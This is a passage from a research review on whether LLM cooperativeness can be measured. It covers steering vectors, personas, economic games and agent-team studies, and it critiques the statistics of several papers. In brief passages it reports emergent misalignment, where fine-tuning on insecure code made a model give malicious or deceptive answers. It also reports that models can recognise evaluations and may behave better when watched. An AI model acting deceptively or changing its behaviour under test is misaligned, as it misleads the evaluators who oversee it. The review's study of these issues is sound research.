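In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from a scenario about currency trading. A trader offers a buyer a discount but still receives the full price if the buyer refuses, so any discount is a gift. In a typical pair of prompts, one called the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent".

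They applied the vectors to an ordinary dictator game in four models. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, while pushing towards fairness moved them towards an equal split. The paper plots these shifts as curves but gives no averages, so their size is hard to compare with the effects in Llama. The vectors seem to have had less effect in the trading scenario, where the wording already led models to keep nearly everything.

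These results show that the vectors still work when the game is described differently. But the trading scenario has the same choices and payoffs as the dictator game, so we can't infer from it whether a model pushed towards fairness would also trust a stranger or contribute to a public good.

Cook and colleagues conclude that personas have a more limited effect than control vectors. They gave seven models 60 personas and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1 to 6 per cent in the other six models.

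The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers aimed the vectors directly at fairness and self-interest, while the personas described people in general terms. One persona was a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. A persona can have a large effect when it names the relevant trait. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the word "selfish" in a persona more than halved giving.

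### Playing a character

Persona prompts are weak evidence for a single trait even when they change every behaviour a researcher measures, because the model may just be following the same description in each game. A persona that changes one behaviour but not another is more informative.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues reported such a split in *When artificial minds negotiate* (2026). They gave 17 openly available models characters at five levels of selfishness, from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly exploits others. The models then played an ultimatum game for 40 euros. Proposers chose between sharing the money equally and keeping 32 euros. Responders chose whether to accept an offer of 8 euros.

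| Selfishness of the assigned character | Proposers who offered an equal split (%) | Responders who accepted 8 euros (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 91 | 69 |
| Middle level | 42 | 92 |
| Highest level | 17 | 75 |

Offers became steadily less fair, but acceptance rose and then fell. The reasons models gave changed in both roles, and the share of answers mentioning fairness fell from 89 per cent at the lowest level to 9 per cent at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the responders adopted their characters' language but not their motives.

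This isn't strong evidence against a single trait, because it is unclear how a more selfish responder should act. A selfish player should accept, since 8 euros is better than nothing. A kind player might also accept, to avoid costing the proposer 32 euros, or might refuse because the offer is unfair. The paper's introduction describes more selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers, but its results show them refusing far more often.

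The averages also hide changes within individual models. The level of selfishness explained only 4 per cent of the variation in responses across the 17 models, but differences in how the models reacted to it explained another 26 per cent. Qwen 2.5 accepted offers less often as its character became more selfish (a correlation of −0.69), while five models accepted every offer at every level.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried prompts that spelled out what each level of selfishness implied for the player's choices. In the five models they tested this way, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to 0.46. A persona can therefore change responses as well as offers, but whether more selfish personas accept more or less often depends on how the prompt describes selfishness.

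In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a one-off dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma under each of 15 role prompts. There were three prompts each for cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and neutral characters. One altruist was a "selfless philanthropist", and one selfish character was a "cunning strategist". The model followed these roles more clearly in the dictator game, although the cooperative characters showed some signs of reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma.

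The roles conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which told every player, including the philanthropists, that the goal was to earn money. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. In a small additional test by Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 had even more all-or-nothing reactions to personas than the open models did.

Other researchers have varied the trait but measured only one cooperative behaviour, so their results can show which descriptions affect that behaviour but not whether others change with it. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts for each trait, one for each extreme. For each word of the answer, it calculates the model's probabilities under both prompts and exaggerates the difference by an adjustable amount. This turns a trait up or down gradually without a new prompt for each level.

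In a dictator game, giving correlated with the strength of honesty-humility at 0.74, agreeableness at 0.49 and emotionality at −0.03. The order matches studies of people, but the sizes of the correlations can't be compared. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.30 for honesty-humility describes natural differences between people, whereas Yeh and colleagues pushed one trait to extremes and kept most other things the same. Their prompt for high honesty-humility also included a line about never taking advantage of others, which comes close to telling the model how to divide the money.

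Yeh and colleagues also had the model play a game about stealing and a game of chicken. The games could have shown whether other behaviours changed along with giving, but they used them only to train a program to estimate the strength of a trait from the model's answers.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers set each of the Big Five personality traits to its highest or lowest value in turn while holding the other four constant. Agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect, according to *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026). Greater cooperation made the older models easier to exploit, while the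 newer models were more cautious with partners who defected.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Kagel and McGee that found a similar link between agreeableness and cooperation in people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In models, however, the result is nearly circular, because psychologists define agreeableness partly as a tendency to cooperate and trust. Telling a model to be extremely agreeable is therefore close to telling it to cooperate.

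### Training on one narrow task

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last without a special prompt or steering vector. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave some malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. The broader change didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code spread to the model's other behaviour.

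Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues described later that year, may help explain how this happens. They are control vectors for character traits, and the work focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. When fine-tuning strengthened one of these traits, the model's internal activity generally shifted along the matching vector.

Narrow training can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly, which makes it more plausible that cooperative behaviours share a cause. But neither team's main tests included cooperation games, and a malicious player might still cooperate throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma as long as doing so benefited it.

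In a direct test, researchers would train a model to give less only in dictator games, using many amounts and wordings so that it couldn't just memorise a number. They would then check whether it also contributed less, trusted less and took more from a common pool.

### What a model does without a character

Researchers can learn little about how a model behaves by default from the range of behaviour they can produce in it. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B could both be generous or selfish, but their defaults differed. With no persona, Gemma 3 gave nothing. It gave more when it had a character to play, and a strong enough control vector pushed it towards equal splits. Llama 3.1 8B gave almost as much with no persona as when the prompt called it generous, and far less when the prompt called it selfish.

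A model's default level of cooperation can also be hard to measure. Before changing any traits, Sakai and colleagues gave each model a personality questionnaire and then added its scores to its prompt. By Hedrih's account, the models cooperated more with their scores in the prompt than without them. All three had rated themselves as more agreeable than the average person, so the scores may have worked as a mild instruction to be nice. Testers who want to measure a model's default behaviour should leave even an accurate description of its personality out of the prompt.

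## Do game scores predict cooperation in realistic work?

A company choosing a model for a team of agents cares more about whether the team finishes its work than about how the model plays a public goods game. The main evidence that game scores predict teamwork comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose 41 models played six games and then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. The researchers conclude that games are a quick way to screen models before an expensive deployment. Their data show an association between game scores and reports, but it is much less clear that cooperativeness explains it.

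### How the 41 models played

The models did far better in some games than in others. Kumar and colleagues call a result near-optimal if it is within 20 per cent of the Pareto optimum. In the weakest-link game, 64 per cent of results were near-optimal, compared with 2.4 per cent in the public goods game and 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game without fines. The researchers also placed every result on a scale from 0 (the Pareto optimum) to 1 (the Nash equilibrium). Weakest-link results were 0.52 closer to the optimum than collective-risk results, while a tenfold increase in model size moved results only about 0.06 closer.

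Some of the gap between games probably comes from the instructions. The weakest-link prompt tells players that everyone does best if they all choose 10, so the 64 per cent partly reflects models following that advice. The common-pool prompt warns that over-extraction depletes the pool, but it doesn't mention that the group does best if nobody takes anything.

The smallest models tended to pick large numbers regardless of the game. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort in the weakest-link game, which looks very cooperative, but took 9.5 to 10 units from the common pool, which looks very greedy. In the collective-risk game they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round. Ten such players would contribute about 900 tokens over the game, when the target is 100. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, took 4.1 to 5.3 units from the pool and contributed 1.0 to 2.1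 tokens a round.

Kumar and colleagues don't report the correlations between games, so their data can't yet show whether the six scores reflect one trait. Some of the correlations could be negative, because the small models gave the most in one game and showed the least restraint in another. A habit of writing large numbers would produce that pattern even in a model with no attitude toward other players. The researchers say that the models show no uniform prosocial bias and that cooperation depends on the structure of the game.

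### A research project on a shared budget

In the second experiment, each run had four teams of two or three agents, all using the same model. One team prepared the data, one built statistical models, one evaluated them, and one wrote the report. Each team worked from files that earlier teams had saved, and could ask those teams for more work. The four topics were animal populations, faults in industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. The data were artificial, so the researchers knew what findings a correct report should contain.

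All four teams paid for the text they read and wrote from one shared pool of credits, which ranged from $0.50 to $10. Some agents could see the remaining budget, some saw only their own team's spending, and some saw neither. Running every combination would have taken 49,200 simulations, so the researchers sampled 3,473 combinations of model and conditions and ran 17,388 simulations in total.

GPT-5.4 mini graded each report from 0 to 1 on three measures. Completeness is the share of the seven required sections that have real content. Quality covers such things as specific numbers, statistical tests and references to other teams' work, which a report can include even if its conclusions are wrong. Accuracy is how well the report captures the true patterns in the data.

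The budget rarely seems to have forced the teams to economise. Based on published prices and token counts, the median model averaged about 20 cents per run, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents, the smallest budget. It also fits this that changing the size of the budget or hiding it had almost no effect on any of the three measures. The agents shared a single goal, so no team gained by letting another down. The project is a realistic test of teamwork but hardly a social dilemma, and a team could fail because its code crashed or it did not save a file.

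### From game scores to reports

To connect the two experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a statistical model with two levels. The first allows for chance in the game scores. If ȳ is a model's average score in a game over many simulations, and SE is the standard error of that average, then

ȳ = θ + error, with error of typical size SE,

where θ is the model's true tendency in that game. The statistical model pulls noisy averages towards the average of all the models. If true tendencies have a standard deviation of 1, a score keeps a share 1/(1 + SE²) of its distance from that average. The largest standard error was 0.253, so even the noisiest score kept about 94 per cent.

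The game scores are therefore measurable in the sense that another set of simulations would give almost the same numbers. About 20 simulations per game are enough for this, and one pass through all six games takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one research project. But this precision applies to repeating the same game with the same prompt. Rewording the prompt moved results by only 0.007 on average, though shifts in opposite directions by different models can cancel out in an average. Huynh and colleagues found such opposite shifts when they rescaled payoffs.

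The second level predicts the grade of model i's reports under condition k:

grade = α + β₁θᵢ₁ + … + β₆θᵢ₆ + (effects of condition k) + (effects of model i's size and abilities) + error.

Each β is the expected change in the grade when a model's score in that game rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. The equations include the six tendencies separately and don't link them to a common disposition. All the estimates in the table except 0.043 have intervals that exclude zero.

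| Game score | More cooperative if | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | Higher | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk payments | Higher | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public goods payments | Higher | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |
| Common-pool extraction | Lower | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Common-pool extraction, with fines | Lower | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
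| O-Ring withdrawal | Unclear | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

If a cooperative disposition led to better reports, the first three rows would be positive and the next two negative. Only 6 of those 15 numbers have the expected sign, and none of those 6 is for report completeness. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that models which put in more effort in the weakest-link game write more accurate reports. That effect is about 2 points out of 100 per standard deviation, and the same models wrote less complete and lower-quality reports.

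The signs of these coefficients are not decisive evidence against a single trait, because each coefficient measures a game's association with the grade when scores on the other five games are held constant. If two games measure nearly the same thing, one may get a positive coefficient and the other a negative one, even though both have the same simple correlation with the grade. For the same reason, the individual coefficients can't support a separate explanation for each game.

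### Overlapping scores and a missing term

The two common-pool games are the clearest case of this problem. Taken literally, the coefficient of 0.651 means that a model one standard deviation above average in extraction would gain about two-thirds of the quality scale. A coefficient that large is possible only because the one for the version with fines is almost as large in the opposite direction, at −0.520. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both games gains about 0.13 (0.651 − 0.520).

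Kumar and colleagues checked their results by estimating the game scores first and then predicting the grades, so that the reports couldn't influence the game scores. The two coefficients for quality shrank to 0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed, at about 0.16. This is typical when predictors overlap, because the data determine their combined effect fairly well but not how much each contributes. The researchers describe the magnitudes as preserved, which is hard to accept when one coefficient fell by a third and the other by half.

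The combined effect also complicates the claim about cooperation, because models that take more from both pools write reports that are rated higher in quality. The researchers suggest that these models simply produce more output at each stage.

They interpret the difference between the two games as sensitivity to institutions, meaning that a model restrains itself when others can fine it. The coefficients for quality fit this reading, since they predict higher quality from models that cut their extraction more when fines were possible, but the coefficients for completeness predict lower completeness from the same models. The difference between two similar scores is also much less reliable than either score alone.

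Another problem is that the prediction uses eleven characteristics of each model but covers only 41 models. The characteristics are six game scores, three benchmark scores, size, and whether the model is a reasoning variant. With 41 models, eleven random numbers per model would explain on average 27.5 per cent of the differences between models (11 divided by 40). The sample is also less varied than it looks, because fifteen of the 41 are Alibaba's Qwen models and some entries are the same weights with reasoning switched on or off.

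The equation printed for the second experiment also has no term for the individual model. It treats the 3,473 results as independent once it has allowed for the listed characteristics. But if a model is bad at, say, saving files, all of its reports will suffer. On average each model contributes about 85 results. If the leftover errors within a model correlate at ρ, the intervals for model characteristics should be wider by a factor of

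√(1 + 84ρ).

At a modest ρ of 0.10, that factor is about 3. The interval for weakest-link effort and accuracy would then run from about −0.015 to 0.053 instead of from 0.008 to 0.030, so it would include zero. The intervals for the O-Ring coefficients would still exclude zero, although the one for accuracy only barely. The true ρ could be smaller or larger, and adding the missing term would show how much it matters.

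Some models also have far more weight in the results than others. A small Granite model appears under 179 conditions, while Gemma 4 31B, from the most cooperative family in the games, appears under only 6.

### What an O-Ring withdrawal means

O-Ring withdrawal is the only game score whose association has the same sign for all three measures, and the result held up in the two-stage check. Kumar and colleagues describe withdrawal as a measure of resource conservation. In their interpretation, models that take less from the shared pool write better reports. But a withdrawal in this game is also the player's contribution to its team, and the player pays 1 token for each unit.

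The paper gives the optimum as 6 units, the smallest equal withdrawal at which both teams succeed. Each player then earns 20 − 6 = 14 tokens, compared with 10 if everyone withdraws 10. Withdrawing more is therefore usually more cooperative up to 6 units and mostly wasteful beyond that. Withdrawing more than 6 can also hurt others. If three members of one team withdraw 10 while everyone else withdraws 6, they drain the pool just enough to make the other team fail.

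A negative coefficient could therefore mean that worse reports come from greedy models, from generous models, or from models that can't work out the right number. The answer depends partly on whether most models' withdrawals were above or below 6, and the paper shows each model's withdrawals only in a plot. The researchers explain the strong link with completeness by saying that one disengaged team can stop the project from finishing. But a disengaged player in this game withdraws nothing, and the coefficient predicts more complete reports from such models.

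The third explanation seems at least as plausible as the other two. Finding the optimum takes some arithmetic, and a model that writes 10 in every game will miss it. Such a model may well struggle with a long data analysis for the same reason.

### Did the cooperative models cooperate at work?

The grades measure the reports, not how the agents treated one another. Kumar and colleagues also counted words related to cooperation and self-interest in the agents' discussions. Models that had played closer to the optimum in the games didn't use significantly more cooperative language or less selfish language. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and there may have been little talk to analyse because the agents exchanged work mostly by reading and writing files.

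A change in the instructions offers a more direct test. The researchers asked some agents to think about what the other agents believed and intended, which psychologists call theory of mind. This moved play in the games 0.035 closer to the optimum. In the research project, it raised the completeness of the reports by 0.023 but had no credible effect on their accuracy or quality. Making the models play more cooperatively did little for their work, but since the shift in the games was small, we wouldn't expect a large effect on the reports even if cooperation mattered.

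### General ability as a rival explanation

Some models may do well in both games and research projects because they are more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed a measure of general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Petrova and Burden later found that capability explained about half of their common factor, so something else may account for the rest.

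Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size, reasoning and scores on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and MATH-500. Game scores still predicted the grades, so the researchers conclude that cooperative disposition can't be reduced to general ability. Higher IFEval scores went with better reports on all three measures. Higher MMLU-Pro scores went with lower quality (−0.094) and completeness (−0.154). Knowledge seems unlikely to make reports worse, and the researchers attribute the negative sign to overlap between MMLU-Pro and the other predictors, a problem that also affects the game scores.

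Controlling for benchmark scores removes only the part of ability that the benchmarks measure. Suppose ability correlates at 0.60 with both a game score and a grade, and is the only reason the two correlate with each other. Their correlation is then 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. A benchmark that measures ability with a reliability of 0.70 correlates with each of them at 0.60 × √0.70, or about 0.50. Controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of (0.36 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.14. With enough data, this would be statistically significant, and a researcher might mistake it for evidence of a disposition separate from ability.

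The controls seem imperfect. Some of the benchmark scores come from developers and others from the researchers' own runs. Qwen3.5 35B has a MATH-500 score of 73.0, well below the 84.8 for the older and much smaller Qwen3 4B. The statistical model allows for chance in the game scores but treats the benchmark scores as exact. None of the three benchmarks tests using software tools or building on long files from others, both of which the research project required throughout.

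More capable models don't always cooperate more, though. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of models harvest a renewable resource, the stronger models generally preserved it better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports the opposite for one pair of models. It tested eight widely used models, instructed to maximise the group's revenue, in a setting where an agent loses nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

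The researchers conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to establish this in general. Even if the correlation in the sample were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.70 to 0.70. The result for o3 does show that a highly capable model can fail at simple cooperation. Self-interest doesn't easily explain the failure, since o3 had nothing to lose by helping and the instructions called for it. Trouble following instructions or keeping track of what others need may be a better explanation.

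Ability could therefore affect different tests in opposite ways. It may help a model find the optimum in O-Ring but also help it see that defecting gives it a higher score in a one-off dilemma. A single adjustment for ability would not correct for both effects.

### Recognising the game, or the test

Models are trained on a great deal of writing about famous games. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma can repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect, or the popular lesson that cooperation is valuable. Its choice may reflect that writing more than how it would treat a partner at work. A model could also recognise that it is being tested and behave as the tester seems to want. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

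Kumar and colleagues' standard prompts give the games' names, such as "Common-Pool Resource Game", and the O-Ring prompt mentions the Challenger disaster, which inspired the name. Their alternative prompts drop most of the names, and the average shift of 0.007 suggests that naming the game makes little difference. But a model could recognise a game from its payoffs alone. The alternative prompts also begin by telling the model it is in a group decision-making study, so neither version hides that this is an experiment. The research project looks much more like ordinary work, so if models behave better when they know they are in a study, the games would overstate how well they cooperate in a project.

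A model may also give a habitual answer whatever the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a collective-risk game in which six players had ten rounds to raise 120 units together. If they fell short, they risked losing all their savings, at odds that varied between games. Each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and the fair share was 2. Most of the models paid about 2 units a round at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and paying gained the group nothing.

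When asked separately which of two choices was better, several of these models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. They understood the stakes but still contributed the same amount whatever the risk. A test at a single level of risk could not have distinguished such a model from one that weighs the danger and decides to do its part. The two might behave very differently in a job where the fair share is not an obvious round number.

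Software errors can also produce false results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) took the unusual step of rechecking its own first release against the raw answers. The program had recorded default values as if models had chosen them, one game had the wrong equilibrium as its target, and an apparent framing effect came from a zero that the analysis had silently filled in. The paper also withdrew a correlation between two kinds of strategic behaviour because the data couldn't show whether it existed. Results for reasoning models are especially at risk because these models may reach their output limit before giving an answer.

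The prompts published in Kumar and colleagues' study have inconsistencies of this sort. In one version of the weakest-link game, a player reads that there are seven others in two groups of five. The public goods prompt describes a group of eight, but also ten players in total, split into two equal groups. In the collective-risk game, the optimum of 1.25 tokens a round fits eight players, not ten. These may be mistakes in the appendix and not in the software, but a reader can't tell from the paper.

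### Agents that share code and resources

Several other tests from 2026 come closer to ordinary work, though none seems to check whether game scores predict the results. *CooperBench* (2026) contains more than 600 programming tasks in 12 software libraries. In each task, two agents build different features that can conflict if the agents don't coordinate. On average, agents succeeded 30 per cent less often when they worked together than when one agent did both jobs, whereas human teams usually gain from an extra member.

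The two features are compatible, so neither agent gives anything up by coordinating. The agents may be willing to cooperate but fail to tell each other what they are changing, so the 30 per cent figure is not a measure of how uncooperative they are.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a test in which two agents work on the same code for different programmers, and each agent may not know that the other exists. The final version has to satisfy both programmers. An agent that serves only its own user could finish its task but break the other agent's work. However, the programmers' requirements are always compatible, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if helping the other programmer made its own user worse off.

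The tools that agents share can greatly affect how well they work together. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested grite, a system that keeps a shared record of tasks and lets agents mark the ones they have claimed. With grite, the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 0.78 to 0.00, and the number of distinct tasks finished per round more than tripled. An evaluator who saw the agents only without grite might have judged them poor at cooperating. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws on studies of shared resources to make a similar point, and argues that evaluations should specify the environment instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model.

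*Explicit Trait Inference for Multiagent Coordination* tests the same intervention in economic games and in more realistic tasks. Agents keep notes on how warm and how competent each partner seems. This cut losses in the games by 45 to 77 per cent and improved results on MultiAgentBench, a set of more complex group tasks, by 3 to 29 per cent. The notes carried over better than the theory-of-mind instruction did in the research project, perhaps because they described a particular partner. But a method that helps in both settings doesn't show that the models with the best game scores also do best at work. To show that, researchers would have to use game scores to predict the work performance of models that weren't used to fit the prediction, preferably from model families that weren't used either. They would also have to check whether adding game scores makes the prediction more accurate than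 using benchmark scores alone.

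## What should a short test of cooperativeness contain?

A tester who can afford 1,000 trials per model could play one game 1,000 times or many games a few times each. The better choice depends on why scores vary. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, splits the variation by source. Suppose a tester plays g games, writes w wordings of each, and runs each wording r times. Then

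reliability = M / (M + G/g + W/(gw) + R/(gwr)).

M is the variance in how cooperative the models are in general. G is the variance from individual models cooperating more in some games than their general level suggests. W is the same for wordings, and R is chance variation between runs. A game in which every model cooperates less doesn't add to G, because the order of the models stays the same.

The table uses invented variances of 0.3 for M, 0.4 for G, 0.2 for W and 0.1 for R.

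| Design | Trials per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One game, one wording, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| One game, 100 wordings, 10 runs of each | 1,000 | 0.43 |
| Ten games, one wording each, 1 run | 10 | 0.81 |
| Ten games, one wording each, 100 runs | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Twenty games, one wording each, 1 run | 20 | 0.90 |

Ten trials on ten games measure cooperativeness much better than 1,000 trials on one game, because repeating a game reduces only the last term of the formula.

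The calculation assumes that each game has its own wording. Suppose instead that all ten games contain the same sentence, such as an instruction to earn as many points as possible, and that sentence shifts a given model's score in the same direction every time. Averaging over the games then doesn't reduce the wording variance, and the reliability of ten games falls from 0.81 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.55. A tester therefore needs to vary the instructions as well as the games.

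### Where the variation comes from in practice

None of the cooperation studies described earlier reports all four variances. The closest example is from research on models' preferences about their own situation. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using each of five prompt formats five times. In one format, for instance, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it stated how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

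Only five models had complete enough data for the main analysis, and the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.35 for these. Hung calculates that doubling the number of repetitions would raise reliability to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

Cooperativeness may not be this hard to measure. The five models largely agreed about the outcomes (their average rankings correlated between 0.62 and 0.95), and no test can reliably separate subjects that hardly differ. The estimates also come from a small sample, in a project by one independent researcher during a research sprint. But they show why the formula can mislead a tester who counts near-copies as new tests. Asking models to choose and asking them to predict their own choice gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, so the second question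 added little. A second prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs may add just as little.

The main source of variation also differs between tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which AI judges rate the answers. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only 5 per cent more, at 120 times the cost.

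In a test of general knowledge, by contrast, the questions accounted for about 80 per cent. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending the rest of the budget. His percentages describe the precision of an average score, not of a ranking of models, so they can't go directly into the formula above, but his advice to run a pilot applies to both average scores and rankings.

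A pilot has to compare models, because an average across models can hide effects on individual ones. In the payoff-scaling experiment, Huynh and colleagues repeated their analysis without Grok, the most erratic model. The average effect of scale then explained only 0.9 per cent of the variance and was not significant, even though scale clearly affected each of the four remaining models.

Similarly, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that scores read from models' internal activity rank the models differently depending on the prompt. Averaging over prompts can fix this, but averaging over more test questions can't.

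Chance variation between runs is often small. Contreras found that questionnaire scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Long games can be an exception. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested Llama 4 Scout without written reasoning in four social dilemmas. In one of them, with the longest history of past play, the model cooperated 66.6 per cent of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, so it must have cooperated almost always in two runs and almost never in the third. Long games need several separate runs because the rounds within a run are not independent observations.

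### A scale with the best score in the middle

A high cooperation rate can mean that a model is easy to exploit. The propensity scales of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allow for this with their hill-shaped curve, on which success is likely when a model's tendency θ lies between an item's lower limit l and upper limit u. In full, the formula is

P(correct) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′h)²,

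where h = (u − l)/2 is half the distance between the limits and a′ = a + e^(1/h) − 1 makes the curve steeper for narrow items. Dividing by σ(a′h)² makes the probability exactly 1 at the midpoint, however narrow the item. At either limit it is about 0.5.

In an example from the cooperativeness rubric of Romero and colleagues, an agent has to process its own batch of 50 files as efficiently as possible. It can process only 10 to avoid working with a partner, process its 50, or process 90 to clear the partner's queue at the risk of slowing itself down. The limits for picking 50 are −2 and +1. If a is 1, an agent at −0.5 always picks 50. The chance of picking 50 falls to about 0.55 at +1, 0.14 at +2 and 0.02 at +3.

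The formula uses only whether the answer was correct, so one wrong answer on this item doesn't show whether the agent did too little or too much. The tester can determine which from the agent's answers to items with other limits. The tester then estimates θ as the value that makes the whole set of answers most likely.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four scales: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They gave each model seven system prompts, ranging from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other, and checked whether the measured tendency changed to match. In 37 of the 48 model-scale combinations, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.90. For introversion, only 4 of the 12 models reached 0.90, and one had a correlation of 0.12. Introversion is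 the most social of the four scales, so this result is a reason for caution about cooperativeness.

These correlations show that the scales detect changes caused by an instruction, but not that the scales can distinguish between models without such an instruction or that the scores predict anything else.

The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. The program used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, either alone or with ratings of the tendencies it calls for. They measured accuracy with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On six existing benchmarks, adding the tendencies raised the score by only 0.0015 when the program had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program had not been trained on the benchmark, adding them raised the score by 0.019,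 and the improvement appeared in 10 of 12 models.

That second gain is probably real but small. Because the added ratings describe the questions rather than the models, the result is better evidence that the rubrics provide useful information about the tasks than that a model's measured tendency predicts its behaviour.

### Cooperativeness from −3 to +3

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness. They describe cooperativeness as a drive to work together on shared goals, and separate it from affiliation (wanting company) and from social value orientation, which they equate with one-sided charity in their rubric. An agent that scores −3 refuses to collaborate even when refusing destroys it. An agent at 0 cooperates when joint work serves its task and declines otherwise, and an agent at +3 helps a partner whatever the damage.

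GPT-4o wrote 420 multiple-choice items for cooperativeness, set in ten high-risk contexts. Each item has three options and is meant to separate two neighbouring levels, such as +1 and +2. One option serves the agent's stated objective, another follows the bias, and the third is wrong for a reason unrelated to cooperation. The third option is useful because a model that often picks it has probably misunderstood the task.

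GPT-5.1 then rated each item against the rubric without seeing the range GPT-4o had stored. The two models' ranges matched exactly for 62.1 per cent of the cooperativeness items, and both ends were within one level for 97.1 per cent. Across all 28 tendencies, the figures were 30.5 and 83.2 per cent. Agreement was therefore higher for cooperativeness, but this shows only that two language models read the same rubric in much the same way. Romero and colleagues state that they haven't used the battery to estimate the tendency of any AI system.

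GPT-5.1 rated each set of items only against that set's own rubric, so we can't tell from these ratings whether cooperativeness is separate from related traits. A cooperativeness item might measure altruism just as well. To check this, researchers would need to rate the same items against several rubrics and then score real models on them.

The larger difficulty is that the scale always treats the answer that serves the agent's stated objective as correct, so it doesn't measure willingness to give something up for a group. If a model's instructions in a one-off prisoner's dilemma are to earn as many points as possible, defecting is correct and cooperating counts as a bias. On the negative side of the scale, collaborating usually benefits the agent, so even a purely selfish agent should do it. A selfish model and a public-spirited one would therefore both score close to 0 if they followed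 the same instructions sensibly.

In some examples, the supposedly over-cooperative choice doesn't even help the partner. In one, a salesperson splits a lead with a colleague, and both narrowly miss their quotas and lose their bonuses. The battery may be a useful pre-deployment test of whether an agent collaborates as much as its job requires, but it can't replace games in which a player gives something up.

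### Changing what causes cooperation

Researchers can also measure how cooperation changes when its causes change. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that this is the only way to measure a disposition at all. A glass is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure its fragility, one increases the force and records how the chance of breaking changes. They write a disposition as

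p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π and the properties θ of the system. For a propensity, the relevant conditions are incentives. A tester has to say exactly which system is under test, propose which conditions matter, define a scale for those conditions before testing, and then vary them and record the behaviour.

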